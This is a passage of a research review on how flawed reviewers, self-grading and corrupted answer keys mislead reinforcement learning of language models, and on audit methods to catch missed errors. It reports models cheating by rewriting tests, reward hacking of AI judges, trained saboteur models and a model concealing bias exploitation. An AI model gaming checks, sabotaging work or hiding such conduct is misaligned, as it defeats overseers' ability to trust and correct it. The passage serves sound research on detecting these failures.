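For example, suppose that ten of the 64 solutions agree on a wrong answer, four are correct, and the remaining 50 give various other wrong answers. The label is wrong, but those 50 solutions (78% of the total) still correctly earn no reward. Zuo and colleagues give this as a main reason why the method works. It can't be the whole explanation, because the rewards on this question still push the policy toward the wrong answer. None of the four correct solutions earns a reward, while ten of the 60 wrong ones do, so J is −0.17. Progress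 has to come from questions where the majority is right, and from skills learned there that carry over to other questions.

Such progress does occur. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on AIME 2024 rose from 12.9% to 40.2%. Qwen models may already have been trained on some of the test questions, but Llama-3.1-8B also improved on MATH-500, from 48.6% to 63.7%. In one run, the trained policy's average score was more than 20 points higher than the untrained policy's majority-vote score, so it had learned more than to repeat its original votes.

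The method depends on the model's existing knowledge. A 1.5-billion-parameter model gained 45 points on the easiest level of MATH-500 and 17 on the hardest. Mistral-Nemo, which solved almost none of the AIME questions beforehand, did not improve on them.

### Why majority voting eventually fails

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, show what happens to a single question if training continues. Let $p$ be the share of solutions that give the majority answer. With a penalty for moving away from the previous policy, the best policy for one round of voting satisfies

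$$\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{1-p_{\text{new}}} = e^{s}\;\frac{p}{1-p}$$

where $s$ is again the amount of optimisation. The formula does not depend on whether the majority answer is correct.

Suppose 40% of a model's solutions give the same wrong answer, 30% give the correct one, and each round of training doubles the odds of the most common answer. After three rounds, 84% of solutions give that wrong answer and 8% give the correct one. The training reward, which is the share of solutions that match the most common answer, has more than doubled. If the correct answer had started at 40%, the same process would have raised accuracy to 84%.

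He et al. prove that if the majority answer never changes and each update makes it more common, the policy eventually gives that answer every time. In practice, each update moves the policy only part of the way there, and learning on one question can change the majority answer on another, which is how the trained models could do better than their initial majority votes.

Early rewards were so accurate because the wrong answers were scattered, and this scatter disappears as solutions converge. Once all solutions to a question give the same answer, their rewards are either all correct or all wrong, so overall reward accuracy falls to the share of questions where the majority answer is correct.

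This pattern appeared when He and colleagues trained a small Qwen3 model on about 17,000 problems. At first, the model performed as well as one trained with the correct answers. Then its accuracy on other tests fell while the training reward kept rising. Gupta and Joshi report that in one such run, reward accuracy dropped from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps. Adjusting the training settings delayed the decline, but even the most stable settings led to collapse by about 1,000 steps. Rewards based on the model's confidence also failed, and some made it write very short or repetitive answers.

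The timing of the collapse depends heavily on the starting model. A Qwen model trained on worked examples of reasoning kept its reward accuracy above 0.8 throughout, while an untuned Llama model collapsed within 40 steps.

Average accuracy can hide the loss of problems a model used to solve. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a period in which correct answers lose their majority and the reward starts to count against them. Gupta and Joshi report that, across three models, training lost 21.6% of problems and newly learned only 0.7%, yet average accuracy stayed flat or rose. This is possible if the policy becomes more consistent on the problems it can still solve. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also shows popular wrong answers becoming more common, and uses an outside tool to check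 the votes.

### Where self-grading works

Small sets of questions largely avoid the collapse. In experiments by He and colleagues, every model trained for 600 steps, but the number of questions varied. Training stayed stable with 128 or fewer questions and collapsed with 512 or more. Training on a test set of 40 questions also worked, and the policy improved both on those questions and on a separate test.

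More surprisingly, a policy improved on other tests after training on 32 problems for which nearly all of its majority answers were wrong. The researchers think a small set changes the policy only locally. After 600 steps, the policy trained on 32 problems had moved about half as far from its starting point as one trained on 512. Some of the improvement may have come from learning to present answers in the right format, which a model can do even when the label is wrong. Either way, the results support training briefly on a small set, but not replacing correct answers with a model's own votes at scale.

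Self-grading can also keep working longer when checking an answer is easier than finding it. In another experiment, He and colleagues had models combine given numbers to reach a target and then check their own arithmetic. Reward accuracy dipped around step 200, as the policy began to exploit the check, but then recovered, and the share of correct solutions kept rising. For an instruction-tuned model, that share rose from just over 60% to more than 80%. The untuned version succeeded with only one of two wordings of the instruction to check its work.

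## Why do mistakes persist after the reviewing improves?

By the time reviewers can detect a mistake, the policy may give the correct answer so rarely that they have almost nothing to reward. Developers may also have stored the mistake in answer keys, tests or training examples, from which later models learn it again. Experiments have shown that later models learn stored mistakes, but the slow recovery of a single model is so far mostly a theoretical result.

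### Recovery within one model

Suppose a flawed reviewer has made a wrong answer dominant, and the developer then brings in a perfect one. Youden's J becomes 1, and the earlier equation for the share of wrong answers, $p$, simplifies to

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,p^{3/2}(1-p)^{3/2}$$

Rad and colleagues solve this exactly. The quantity $(2p-1)/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ falls at a steady rate of $\eta/2$ and reaches zero when half of the answers are correct. The time to get back to 50% correct is therefore

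$$T = \frac{2}{\eta}\cdot\frac{2p-1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

This formula assumes that each update uses a very large group of answers. In practice a group might have eight, and often none is correct. The last column below repeats the calculation with the update averaged over all possible groups of eight. Times are in units of $1/\eta$ and are useful only for comparison.

| Wrong answers at the start | Time to 50% correct, very large groups | Chance that a group of eight contains a correct answer | Time to 50% correct, groups of eight |
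|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5.3 | 57% | 6.4 |
| 99% | 19.7 | 7.7% | 44 |
| 99.9% | 63.2 | 0.8% | about 390 |

Small groups slow recovery because they limit how strongly training can reward a rare success. When 99.9% of answers are wrong, a correct one in a very large group gets an advantage of about +32, which partly makes up for its rarity. In a group of eight, a lone correct answer gets only +2.65, and a group with no correct answer has no effect.

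The equation does not make mistakes harder to remove than to learn. With the reviewer described earlier, whose J is −0.2, training takes about 33 units to raise the share of wrong answers from 50% to 90%, and a perfect reviewer reverses this in 5.3. Recovery is slow only if wrong answers have become very common or the new reviewer is better but still imperfect. With a reviewer that accepts 80% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, recovering from 99% wrong takes about 100 units even with very large groups, five times as long as with a perfect reviewer, because correct answers stand out less among so many accepted wrong ones.

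A real run may end long before then. If a question comes up three times in training, with eight answers sampled each time, a policy that is right once in a thousand attempts has a 2.4% chance of producing at least one correct answer to reward. But the equation treats each question separately, and practice on other questions could make the correct answer more likely again. The times therefore show how quickly the difficulty grows, but they can't be used to predict how long a particular model would take.

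### When the answer key contains the mistake

Developers reuse approved outputs in several ways that can preserve a mistake. Suppose a reviewer approved the "/safedir" function, and a developer then generated tests by running it and recording its outputs. A later program that correctly refuses to open "/safedir_old/passwords.txt" would fail those tests. The reward won't change until someone corrects the tests, even if the reviewer now understands the fault.

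Old comparisons can have a similar effect on a reward model. Suppose reviewers preferred the faulty version in 60% of 900 comparisons, then learned to spot the fault and preferred it in only 10% of the next 100. In the combined data the faulty version still wins 55% of the time, so a reward model trained on all of it scores that version slightly higher. The developer would need 225 new comparisons in total for the reward model to score the two versions equally.

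In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) tested what happens when an answer key contains the policy's own mistakes. They started with mathematics problems in which other researchers had replaced the reference answers with supposedly wrong ones from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. In a sample of 20, eight were right. Zhu and Kang used GPT-5 Pro, a stronger judge and manual checks to remove such cases, 16.4% of the total, which left 12,769 problems with wrong references. They then trained the same Qwen model with GRPO, mixing these problems with correctly labelled ones in different proportions.

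Across five mathematics tests, the average loss was 1.5 points when 10% of the reference answers were wrong and 9.8 points when all of them were. The larger loss left the model about level with one rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. Even if the verifier compared the model's answer with the reference accurately, it could still reward a wrong answer because the reference was wrong.

The average training reward was 149% higher with the wrong references than with the correct ones. Zhu and Kang call this a confirmation bias loop, in which the model earns rewards for answers it already tends to give and stops exploring others. The high reward is partly a result of the experiment's design, since the wrong references came from the model and were easy for it to match.

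The researchers also found direct evidence of lost exploration. They gave each model several attempts at a problem and counted it as solved if any attempt was correct. The model trained on wrong references solved up to 6.1% fewer problems than the untrained model, and did better only when each had a single attempt. Training on the correct references increased the number of problems solved at every number of attempts, so the wrong references caused the loss, not reinforcement learning in general.

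Zhu and Kang found that random whole numbers did more harm as references than a model's own mistakes. Accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below that of the untrained model. Random references are probably easier to notice, though, because a policy can rarely match them and its reward would stay low.

Human mistakes in an answer key also lower accuracy. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from BIRD, a widely used dataset for turning questions into database queries, and found errors in 372 of them. Unlike the errors in the mathematics experiment, these were already in the dataset. Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7 to 12.1 points higher when trained on the corrected examples instead of the originals.

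### A habit inherited from approved examples

A later model can also learn a way of earning approval without learning any particular wrong answer. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models a number puzzle as two Python files. One file held the puzzle and a space for the solution, and the other held the test. A model could solve the puzzle by combining the given numbers to reach a target, or it could rewrite either file to make the test pass. The researchers could always check the solution against the original puzzle, so they knew the true reward.

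They first collected 16,000 worked examples from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test, a common way to prepare training data. Nobody had asked o4-mini to cheat, but it sometimes did when it could not find a solution. About 1.2% of the approved examples, fewer than 200, had passed by cheating.

Without fine-tuning on the approved examples, two of eight models learned to cheat during reinforcement learning. The researchers fine-tuned the other six on those examples and repeated the reinforcement learning. Cheating by Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B then peaked at 80–90% of attempts. Two smaller models cheated less than 20% of the time, and Llama-3.1-8B hardly ever did.

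The models almost never cheated immediately after fine-tuning, so a developer who sampled a few hundred outputs at that stage could easily have missed the problem. Reinforcement learning made the cheating noticeable within about 100 steps. The fine-tuning examples had taught the models a shortcut that they had not found through their own exploration.

Khalifa and colleagues also removed the cheating examples and repeated both stages with Qwen2.5-7B. Cheating then stayed near zero, which is good evidence that those few examples caused the earlier cheating. In another experiment, they kept the number of examples at 2,000 and varied the proportion that contained cheating. Three small models learned to cheat sooner when that proportion was 10% or 20% than when it was 5%.

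The examples also partly determined how the model cheated. Qwen2.5-7B almost always rewrote the test, whereas a model that had discovered cheating without the examples changed the puzzle's target to a number it could reach. After this training, Qwen2.5-7B also cheated on HumanEval, a benchmark of ordinary programming problems, where it could see some of the tests but could not rewrite them. An AI monitor judged that 38% of its solutions that passed the visible tests had exploited them, for example by copying the expected outputs into the code, compared with 3% before any of this training. These percentages are approximate because the monitor's agreement with human labels was moderate to substantial.

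These results don't show that the habit would persist under better reviewing. The policy could still rewrite the test during reinforcement learning, so it kept earning rewards for cheating. A verifier that used a protected copy of the test would presumably have discouraged the cheating. But the transfer to HumanEval suggests that even after one loophole is closed, a policy may remain more likely to look for others.

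### How much can bias grow across generations?

Models can keep inheriting mistakes for many generations if each one produces some of the data for the next. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, worked out when this process stays stable. They studied supervised learning, in which a model learns to reproduce labels and receives no reward. The first model learns from examples labelled by people. In each later round, people label $m$ new examples, the current model labels $k$ more, and the developer trains a new model on everything collected so far.

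They measure bias with a statistic, such as the share of images that a model labels as showing a woman. Their condition for stability is consistent calibration. A training method satisfies it with error $\delta$ if, on average, the statistic for the model's outputs differs from that for its training data by at most $\delta$. The model may therefore reproduce a bias in the data, but if $\delta$ is small, it can exaggerate that bias only slightly.

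To see why this limits the total, let $b$ be the excess bias in the data after many rounds. A model trained on these data has an excess of at most $b+\delta$, and it labels a fraction $k/(m+k)$ of the new examples. People's labels add no excess, so the data settle where

$$b = \frac{k}{m+k}(b+\delta), \quad\text{which gives}\quad b = \frac{k}{m}\,\delta$$

The model's own excess bias is then at most

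$$b+\delta = \frac{m+k}{m}\,\delta$$

If the model labels half of the new examples, the bias can reach $2\delta$, and if it labels 80% of them, $5\delta$. Without new human labels, the bias has no upper limit, because each generation can add another $\delta$. Taori and Hashimoto prove that the bound holds at every round, provided $\delta$ does not grow as the dataset gets larger.

Whether $\delta$ is small depends on how the model chooses its labels. Suppose two thirds of the healthcare workers in a set of images are nurses and one third are doctors, but the images don't show which are which. If the model always chooses the most likely label, it calls all of them nurses, and the next dataset contains far too many nurse labels. If it instead samples labels in proportion to their probabilities, it calls about two thirds of them nurses, so the balance stays roughly the same.

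The experiments mostly followed this pattern:

| Task and statistic | Before feedback | After feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying images: share labelled as dogs | about 50% | 0.8 points higher after 90 rounds |
| Labelling people in activities: share labelled female (true share 70%) | 90% | 97% after 16 rounds |
| Completing text by sampling: quotation marks per output | 0.4 | 0.6 after 13 rounds |
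| Completing text by searching for the likeliest output: quotation marks per output | 2.5 | 5.7 after 13 rounds |

In all four cases, models labelled 80% of the new data. The dog classifier's overall accuracy also rose by 1.6 points because it had more data, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have seen an improvement. In the last case, the growth exceeded the theoretical bound. Taori and Hashimoto had estimated $\delta$ from the first model alone, which can make the bound too low, and a language model used this way was not guaranteed to be calibrated.

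The arithmetic of accumulation should also apply to reinforcement learning, but the result may be less reassuring there, because reinforcement learning deliberately moves the policy away from the proportions in its data. In the earlier muscle example, reviewers preferred agreement in 60% of comparisons, and enough optimisation raised the policy's agreement from 20% to 94%. With a $\delta$ that large, the bound guarantees nothing useful. Developers also usually keep only approved outputs, which can add bias that the theory does not include.

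The theory also treats people's labels as the standard for measuring bias, so it offers no protection against a mistake that those people share.

### Clinical models that learn from their own effects

Hospitals could face a more serious form of this loop, because a prediction can change what happens to a patient. *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) describes a model that predicts which intensive-care patients will die. If the model wrongly predicts a death and doctors trust it, the patient may receive palliative care instead of treatment and die as a result. The hospital's records then appear to confirm the prediction, and the next version of the model learns from them.

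The researchers simulated this with records of about 31,000 intensive-care stays. Whenever the model wrongly predicted a death, they changed the patient's recorded outcome to death, then retrained the model on the altered records. Its false positive rate, the share of survivors it predicted would die, kept rising, but a standard measure of how well it ranked patients by risk stayed stable over 50 updates. The order of the patients barely changed, but the model placed more of them above the cut-off for predicting death.

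Regular retraining produced a much better model than training once when the records were accurate, but a worse one when the records were altered. A developer in the second case has to choose between letting the model grow out of date and retraining it on its own mistakes.

*Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022) tested whether corrupted labels could be found afterwards. On income data, three detection methods found random label errors more often than chance, but had more trouble with errors the model had caused. On credit data, none of them found the model's errors more often than chance. This may be partly because these errors follow a pattern the model has already learned, so they don't look out of place.

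The harm also depended on whether the developers kept older data. Frequent updates made the model deteriorate faster than occasional ones if the developers discarded old records as new ones arrived, but were no worse if they kept the original records. This is a reason to keep data from before a suspect reviewer was in use, though nobody has shown that the benefit carries over to reinforcement learning.

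Both studies simulate the worst case, and most of their experiments assume that every false positive becomes a false label. Correct predictions can also corrupt records, because a warning that leads to treatment that saves the patient looks like a false alarm. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) shows that repeated retraining on such records can settle on scores that predict their own effect, or swing between two values.

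The main parallel with reinforcement learning is that later labels are no longer independent of the model, so their agreement with it becomes weak evidence that either is right. But a mistaken approval is easier to undo than a changed medical outcome. No one can observe how a patient would have fared under different treatment, whereas a better reviewer can judge a program again if the developer kept it and knows to recheck it.

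### Reviewers and benchmarks that adapt to the model

A reviewer's standards can shift while the policy is changing. In the studies described earlier, approval rose among people who repeatedly reviewed AI agents' code, and bias grew among people who saw a biased network's answers. Neither study involved training a new model on the changed judgements, so the full loop between people and a language model remains a conjecture.

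Reviewers could in principle also slow the loop by trusting the model less as its errors increase. Adam and colleagues simulated doctors who trusted the clinical model less as its false positive rate rose. This slowed the increase for one type of model but not for another, whose false positive rate on the original data had fallen, so the doctors trusted it more. The simulated doctors also learned the error rate from uncorrupted records, which real doctors would not have. A reviewer who cannot detect the model's errors would see no reason to trust it less.

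An automated judge that learns from its own verdicts could become steadily more lenient. Xie and Zhang (2024), in *Automating Data Annotation under Strategic Human Agents*, analyse a college that retrains an admissions model each year, partly on the model's own past decisions, while applicants improve their applications to suit the latest model. They prove that, under their assumptions, the share of applicants accepted rises every year. If the college adds too few human-labelled examples, it eventually accepts everyone. Under some conditions, the share of applicants who are truly qualified falls after the first year, because fewer need to improve as standards loosen, though it never falls below its level before applicants began to adapt.

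A policy could behave like the applicants, and a reward model like the college. This is only an analogy, since the proof assumes simple classifiers and applicants whose changes make them better qualified. A policy that could also gain approval without improving might do worse.

Human experts can perpetuate mistakes without any AI. *Feedback Loop Failure Modes in Medical Diagnosis* uses simulations to explore how this could happen in medicine. Researchers learn what a disease looks like from diagnosed cases, and doctors use that knowledge to diagnose new ones. If doctors tend to miss an unusual form of the disease, it rarely enters the research, so future doctors are less likely to recognise it. Similarly, guidelines for reviewing AI output could leave out a fault because no reviewer had ever reported it.

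Benchmarks can hide a persistent mistake if their answer keys contain it too. Zhu and Kang evaluated their database models on a corrected version of BIRD's test set because 161 of the 498 original questions needed corrections. Gupta and Joshi report errors in 11% of HumanEval's reference solutions. If a model and an answer key share a mistake on 5% of questions, correcting the model lowers its score by five points. A developer choosing between the two versions by score would keep the one with the mistake. How often this happens is unknown, but it becomes more likely as developers use AI models to write the answer keys.

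## How can an audit find errors that the reviewers miss?

To find errors that reviewers miss, an audit needs information from outside the training loop, such as an expert's slower review, deliberately planted errors, or a record of what happened after people used the output. Approval rates can't show whether reviewers are missing errors, because they rise both when the policy improves and when it learns to make errors that reviewers don't notice. Agreement between reviewers can also rise in both cases, because training removes the faults that only some reviewers notice, leaving a larger share of outputs that they all accept.

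*BAITBENCH* (2026) tests whether AI agents exploit shortcuts planted in machine-learning tasks. In 93.6% of 1,258 runs, two AI judges agreed on whether the agent had exploited a shortcut. The researchers compared them with a third judge, but did not treat its verdicts as the truth either. That seems right, since judges can also agree because they make the same mistake.

### Blind re-examination by experts

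The simplest audit is to draw approved outputs at random and have better-informed experts examine them without time pressure. Suppose they find no errors in 300. If a fraction $r$ of all approved outputs were wrong, the chance of drawing 300 correct ones would be $(1-r)^{300}$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$r = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.01$$

With 95% confidence, then, at most about 1% of approved outputs are wrong. A common approximation for this limit is $3/n$, where $n$ is the sample size.

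The limit holds only if the experts catch every error. If they catch 80% of errors, the limit rises to about 1.2%. If they catch 45%, as reviewers did with silent defects in the coding experiment, it rises to 2.2%. If the experts cannot detect a fault that the reviewers also miss, clean samples put no limit on how common that fault is, however many the experts check.

The 1% is also an average over all kinds of output. If 2% of the approved programs check file paths, a sample of 300 will contain about six of them. Even if all six are clean, the fault rate in that category could be as high as 39%.

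Experts also raise false alarms. An expert who wrongly rejects 2% of correct programs would report about six errors in 300 of them, so a second expert should confirm each reported error.

Auditors can't estimate the reviewer's false positive rate by sampling only approved outputs. In the invented counts for 1,000 programs, the reviewer approved 660, of which 120 were wrong. Auditors who sampled only approved programs would estimate that about 18% of them are wrong, but the false positive rate is 30%, because the reviewer approved 120 of the 400 wrong programs. To estimate that rate, auditors also need a sample of rejected programs. They can then weight the two samples by the overall approval rate and calculate Youden's J.

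The experts should not know the first verdict. The best data on this come from breast cancer screening in England, where two readers examine each woman's X-ray images and decide whether to recall her for tests. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, analysed 1.1 million screenings, in about a third of which the second reader could not see the first reader's decision. These are the second reader's recall rates for women attending their first screening:

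| First reader's decision | Second reader could see it | Second reader could not see it |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 74.7% | 69.8% |
| No recall | 2.3% | 2.3% |

Second readers tended to follow a decision to recall, but seeing a decision not to recall made no difference. Auditing approved outputs is more like seeing a decision not to recall, so these figures are weak evidence that seeing an approval makes an expert miss errors. The study was also observational, and blinded and unblinded readers mostly worked at different centres. However, Cooper and colleagues cite a Dutch study in which double reading found 83% of cancers when the second reader was blinded and 76% when they were not.

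Blinding takes little effort, so auditors might as well use it, but they should enforce it in software. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* notes that British reporting systems let second readers unblind themselves. In an audit of a training run, the experts should not see the reward or the training step either, since both give clues about what to expect.

### Planted errors

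An auditor can plant known errors among real outputs and count how many the reviewers catch. Airport security does this with software that inserts images of weapons or explosives into X-ray images of passengers' bags and records whether the screener reports them. Screeners don't know which bags are tests, so the results reflect their attention during ordinary work.

The catch rate also gives an estimate of how many natural errors remain. Suppose reviewers catch 60 of 100 planted errors and find 120 natural ones in the same batch. If they catch natural errors at the same 60% rate, there were $120/0.6 = 200$ in total, and 80 remain. Chance variation in the catch rate alone makes any total from about 170 to 240 plausible.

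The larger uncertainty is whether planted and natural errors are equally hard to find. If reviewers catch only 30% of the natural errors, there are 400 in total. McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT, and asked them to check that an AI critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts. People found these bugs harder to catch than natural ones, and the bugs were more severe on average. But a person had already caught the natural bugs in the comparison, so those were bound to be fairly easy to catch. Nobody can make the same comparison with natural bugs that everyone has missed.

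Planted errors also have to match what the policy writes. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* tested how often AI judges accepted worthless answers, such as an opening phrase with nothing after it, on 471 mathematics problems. The researchers grouped the answers into 14 families, but tested the exact string that a policy was most likely to produce. A single string's acceptance rate could differ from its family's average by as much as 67 percentage points. An audit that tested a few typical members of each family could therefore have badly misjudged the risk.

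Automated reviewers are easy to test in this way, because a program can generate thousands of wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi describe an automated attacker that tried to get wrong patches past the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. It succeeded on 18.4% of sampled tasks with one attempt and 28.5% with repeated attempts. These rates are for a program that was trying to beat the tests, and a policy that isn't searching for loopholes might find far fewer.

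Developers have to keep planted errors out of the training data. Otherwise, whenever a reviewer approved one, training would reinforce it.

### Overlap between two reviewers

The overlap between two reviewers' findings can also indicate how many errors both missed. Suppose one reviewer finds 40 errors, another finds 30 in the same outputs, and 20 appear on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first one's errors. If that reviewer finds half of all errors, the total is

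$$N = \frac{40 \times 30}{20} = 60$$

Together they found 50 different errors, so ten remain. Ecologists call this method capture-recapture and use it to estimate fish populations by marking the fish they catch and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch.

The method assumes that one reviewer finding an error does not make the other reviewer more likely to find it. If the outputs contain another 50 errors that neither reviewer can see, both lists stay the same and the estimate is still 60, although the true total is 110.

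A milder difference in difficulty causes the same problem. Suppose there are 50 easy errors, which each of two reviewers catches 80% of the time, and 50 hard ones, which each catches 10% of the time. On average, each reviewer finds 45 errors, 32.5 of which the other also finds, which gives an estimate of 62 errors instead of 100. Real reviewers probably find some errors easier than others, so the estimate is best treated as a minimum. With three or more reviewers, auditors can detect some of this dependence from the pattern of overlaps, but errors that no reviewer finds still don't appear in the data.

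Many audits use the second reviewer only to check what the first one reported. *Occamy-1.0* (2026) describes an audit of 4,352 records of an AI agent's work, in which every suspicious case received an independent second review. The researchers confirmed four cases of cheating, all on the same task. The second review could remove false alarms, but it could not find cases that the earlier stages had missed. If the researchers had also sent some of the unsuspicious records for a second review, they could have estimated how many cases they had missed.

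### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to estimate each reviewer's error rates when nobody knows the right answers. The method requires several reviewers' verdicts on the same outputs. Let $\pi$ be the share of outputs that are wrong, $s_j$ the probability that reviewer $j$ rejects a wrong output, and $f_j$ the probability that they reject a correct one. Let $v_{ij}$ be 1 if reviewer $j$ rejects output $i$ and 0 otherwise.

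The method starts from a guess, such as the majority verdict, and alternates between two steps. The first calculates the probability $w_i$ that each output is wrong, given the current estimates:

$$w_i = \frac{\pi \prod_j s_j^{v_{ij}}(1-s_j)^{1-v_{ij}}}{\pi \prod_j s_j^{v_{ij}}(1-s_j)^{1-v_{ij}} + (1-\pi)\prod_j f_j^{v_{ij}}(1-f_j)^{1-v_{ij}}}$$

The second updates the estimates, counting each output as partly wrong and partly correct:

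$$\pi = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i w_i, \qquad s_j = \frac{\sum_i w_i v_{ij}}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad f_j = \frac{\sum_i (1-w_i) v_{ij}}{\sum_i (1-w_i)}$$

The steps repeat until the numbers stop changing. Suppose 20% of outputs are wrong, and each of three reviewers rejects 80% of wrong outputs and 10% of correct ones. An output then has a 78% chance of being wrong if exactly two reviewers reject it and a 9% chance if only one does.

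The method generally needs at least three reviewers. Two reviewers' verdicts form four combinations, but only three of the frequencies are independent because all four add up to 100%. Three numbers are too few to estimate the five unknowns. With three reviewers, there are seven independent frequencies and seven unknowns. Auditors must also assume that the reviewers are better than chance overall, because swapping the labels "correct" and "wrong" would fit the verdicts equally well.

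Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the reviewers' errors are independent once we know whether the output is correct. Shared blind spots break this assumption without leaving any sign in the data. Take 1,000 outputs, of which 700 are correct, 200 have visible errors and 100 have errors that look correct to all three reviewers. The reviewers treat those 100 exactly like correct outputs, so their verdicts follow the same pattern as for 800 correct outputs and 200 wrong ones:

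| | Estimate from the verdicts | Truth |
|---|---|---|
| Share of outputs that are wrong | 20% | 30% |
| Wrong outputs that each reviewer rejects | 80% | 57% |
| Youden's J | 0.70 | 0.47 |

More outputs would make the wrong estimate more precise but no more accurate. This matters in practice because AI judges' errors are often correlated. Gupta and Joshi describe a newer method that allows for shared causes of error and that beat majority voting on most benchmarks. But in Kohli's study of nine judges, better ways of combining their verdicts closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and nine independent judges.

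Verdicts from several reviewers can still help decide which outputs experts should examine. One filter in *Judging the Judges* (2026) removes the outputs that the AI judges disagree about most from training. The paper warns that this could discard cases in which one judge correctly reports a safety problem that the others miss. An audit can instead send the disputed outputs to experts, along with a random sample of the outputs that every judge accepted.

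### Waiting for outcomes

The results of using an output can expose errors that no reviewer saw. Cooper and colleagues judged the accuracy of screening this way. They counted a decision not to recall a woman as a miss if doctors diagnosed her with cancer within three years, before her next routine screening. For software, the equivalent would be bug reports, withdrawn changes or security breaches.

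An audit can check reviewers' judgments against later outcomes instead of other opinions, but the records have to be complete. The screening study counted a woman with no follow-up data as correctly cleared, which could make the readers look more accurate than they were. Similarly, a developer who treats the absence of a bug report as proof of correctness would consider the code with the "/safedir" fault sound until someone attacked it.

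Outcomes also arrive late. By the time a bug report comes in, the developer may have trained several newer policies on the same reviewer's verdicts. In some settings the reviewer's decision also changes the outcome, as with the hospital models whose false predictions of death could come true. Outcome records are probably most useful for discovering kinds of error that nobody thought to look for. Auditors can then search for those errors in newer outputs.

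### Auditing the current policy by type of error

Because training changes which mistakes the policy makes, auditors need new samples of its outputs as the run proceeds.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) includes an audit of this kind, repeated every 20 training steps. The current policy answered questions unlike those in training, and both the training judge and a stronger judge from a different model family graded every answer. The researchers tracked the gap between the two scores and the share of criteria that the training judge credited but the stronger judge rejected. They argue that a fixed bias in either judge cannot create or hide a growing gap, because it shifts that judge's scores by a constant amount. This is true of a judge that is equally generous to every answer, but if both judges have the same blind spot, their scores will rise together as the policy exploits it, and the gap will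 not grow.

Some audits don't need correct verdicts. Gupta and Joshi report that rephrasing the outputs of a policy trained against a reward model for reasoning steps removed 43% of the policy's gain in reward. Rewording should not affect whether reasoning is valid, so much of the gain must have come from style. However, this test would miss a failure to detect false claims, because a false claim is still false after it is rephrased.

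Averages can hide serious errors that an audit has found. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested Anthropic's auditing methods on five models, three of which they had trained to sabotage the company's work. In each audit, an AI agent produced about 2,100 test conversations, with scores and summaries. The agent's overall report and average scores exposed only one saboteur, but a human auditor who read the highest-scoring conversations identified all five models correctly within two hours. The individual scores had almost always flagged the sabotage, but many examples of milder misbehaviour obscured it. These saboteurs did not try to hide, and the auditor knew that some of the models might be saboteurs, so a routine audit for an unknown fault would be harder.

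Gupta and Joshi propose a reporting protocol that would make many of these problems visible to outsiders. It asks researchers to report:

- how often the verifier wrongly accepts or rejects what the policy writes (or J, with its margin of error), measured when training begins and again when it ends;
- whether the errors are random or systematic, and how model-based verifiers respond to deliberate attempts to fool them;
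- a trusted reward alongside the training reward, for both the best and the final version of the policy;
- results broken down by problem and by category;
- the verifier's exact version and settings, and whether anyone has checked the reference answers.

They also ask researchers to release the verdicts themselves, so that others can look for blind spots the original team had not considered. Measuring a verifier's accuracy only at the start and end of a run would show that it had fallen, but not when. A developer who wants to stop a run in time needs to check more often.

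### Agents that read the training logs

An AI agent can search far more training outputs than people can read. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* tested one on the six runs in which a policy had learned to exploit a planted bias in its judge. The agent could see the questions, answers, rubrics, training step and overall score, but not the judge, the planted bonus or the score without the bonus. It compared early and late answers, guessed what the policy was exploiting, and then searched for the step at which the behaviour began to increase sharply.

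The agent flagged all six runs. In five, its better version placed the start of the exploitation within 16 steps of the researchers' estimate. It was 82 steps late in the sixth, where the policy had adopted the rewarded format very gradually. General-purpose coding agents given the same logs also flagged all six runs but were less accurate about the timing. A simpler monitor, which judged three answers at each of 16 steps without comparing steps, missed three runs. The agent cost about five cents per run.

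These results do not measure how often the agent raises false alarms. An agent that raised an alert on every log would also have flagged all six. Two other policies in the same project never exploited their planted biases, but the researchers did not report running the agent on them.

The agent sometimes misidentified what the policy was doing. When the judge rewarded friendly closing phrases, one version of the agent blamed longer answers and the other blamed padding, so people would still have to work out which behaviour was earning the extra reward. All four planted biases also concerned style or format, which leave visible patterns across many answers. Errors of substance may be much harder to spot. Gupta and Joshi describe a detector that looks for cheating by coding agents. Its score rose from 0.45 to 0.63, where 1 is perfect, when it could compare ten attempts at once, but its scores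 for cheating that depended on meaning stayed between 0 and 0.4.

### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one team gives a model a hidden flaw and other teams try to find it. Anthropic ran one in 2025 with four auditing teams, using a model it had trained to exploit biases in reward models and to conceal that it did so. Three teams discovered this objective, and the one that didn't had no access to the model's weights or training data.

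Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B. They first trained it on invented documents describing 52 biases, such as a preference for answers that recommend films or put chocolate in recipes. They then trained it to prefer answers that exploited some of these biases, and finally to deny doing so when questioned. The model also exploited biases left out of the second stage, so it had learned something more general than the specific biases it was trained to exploit.

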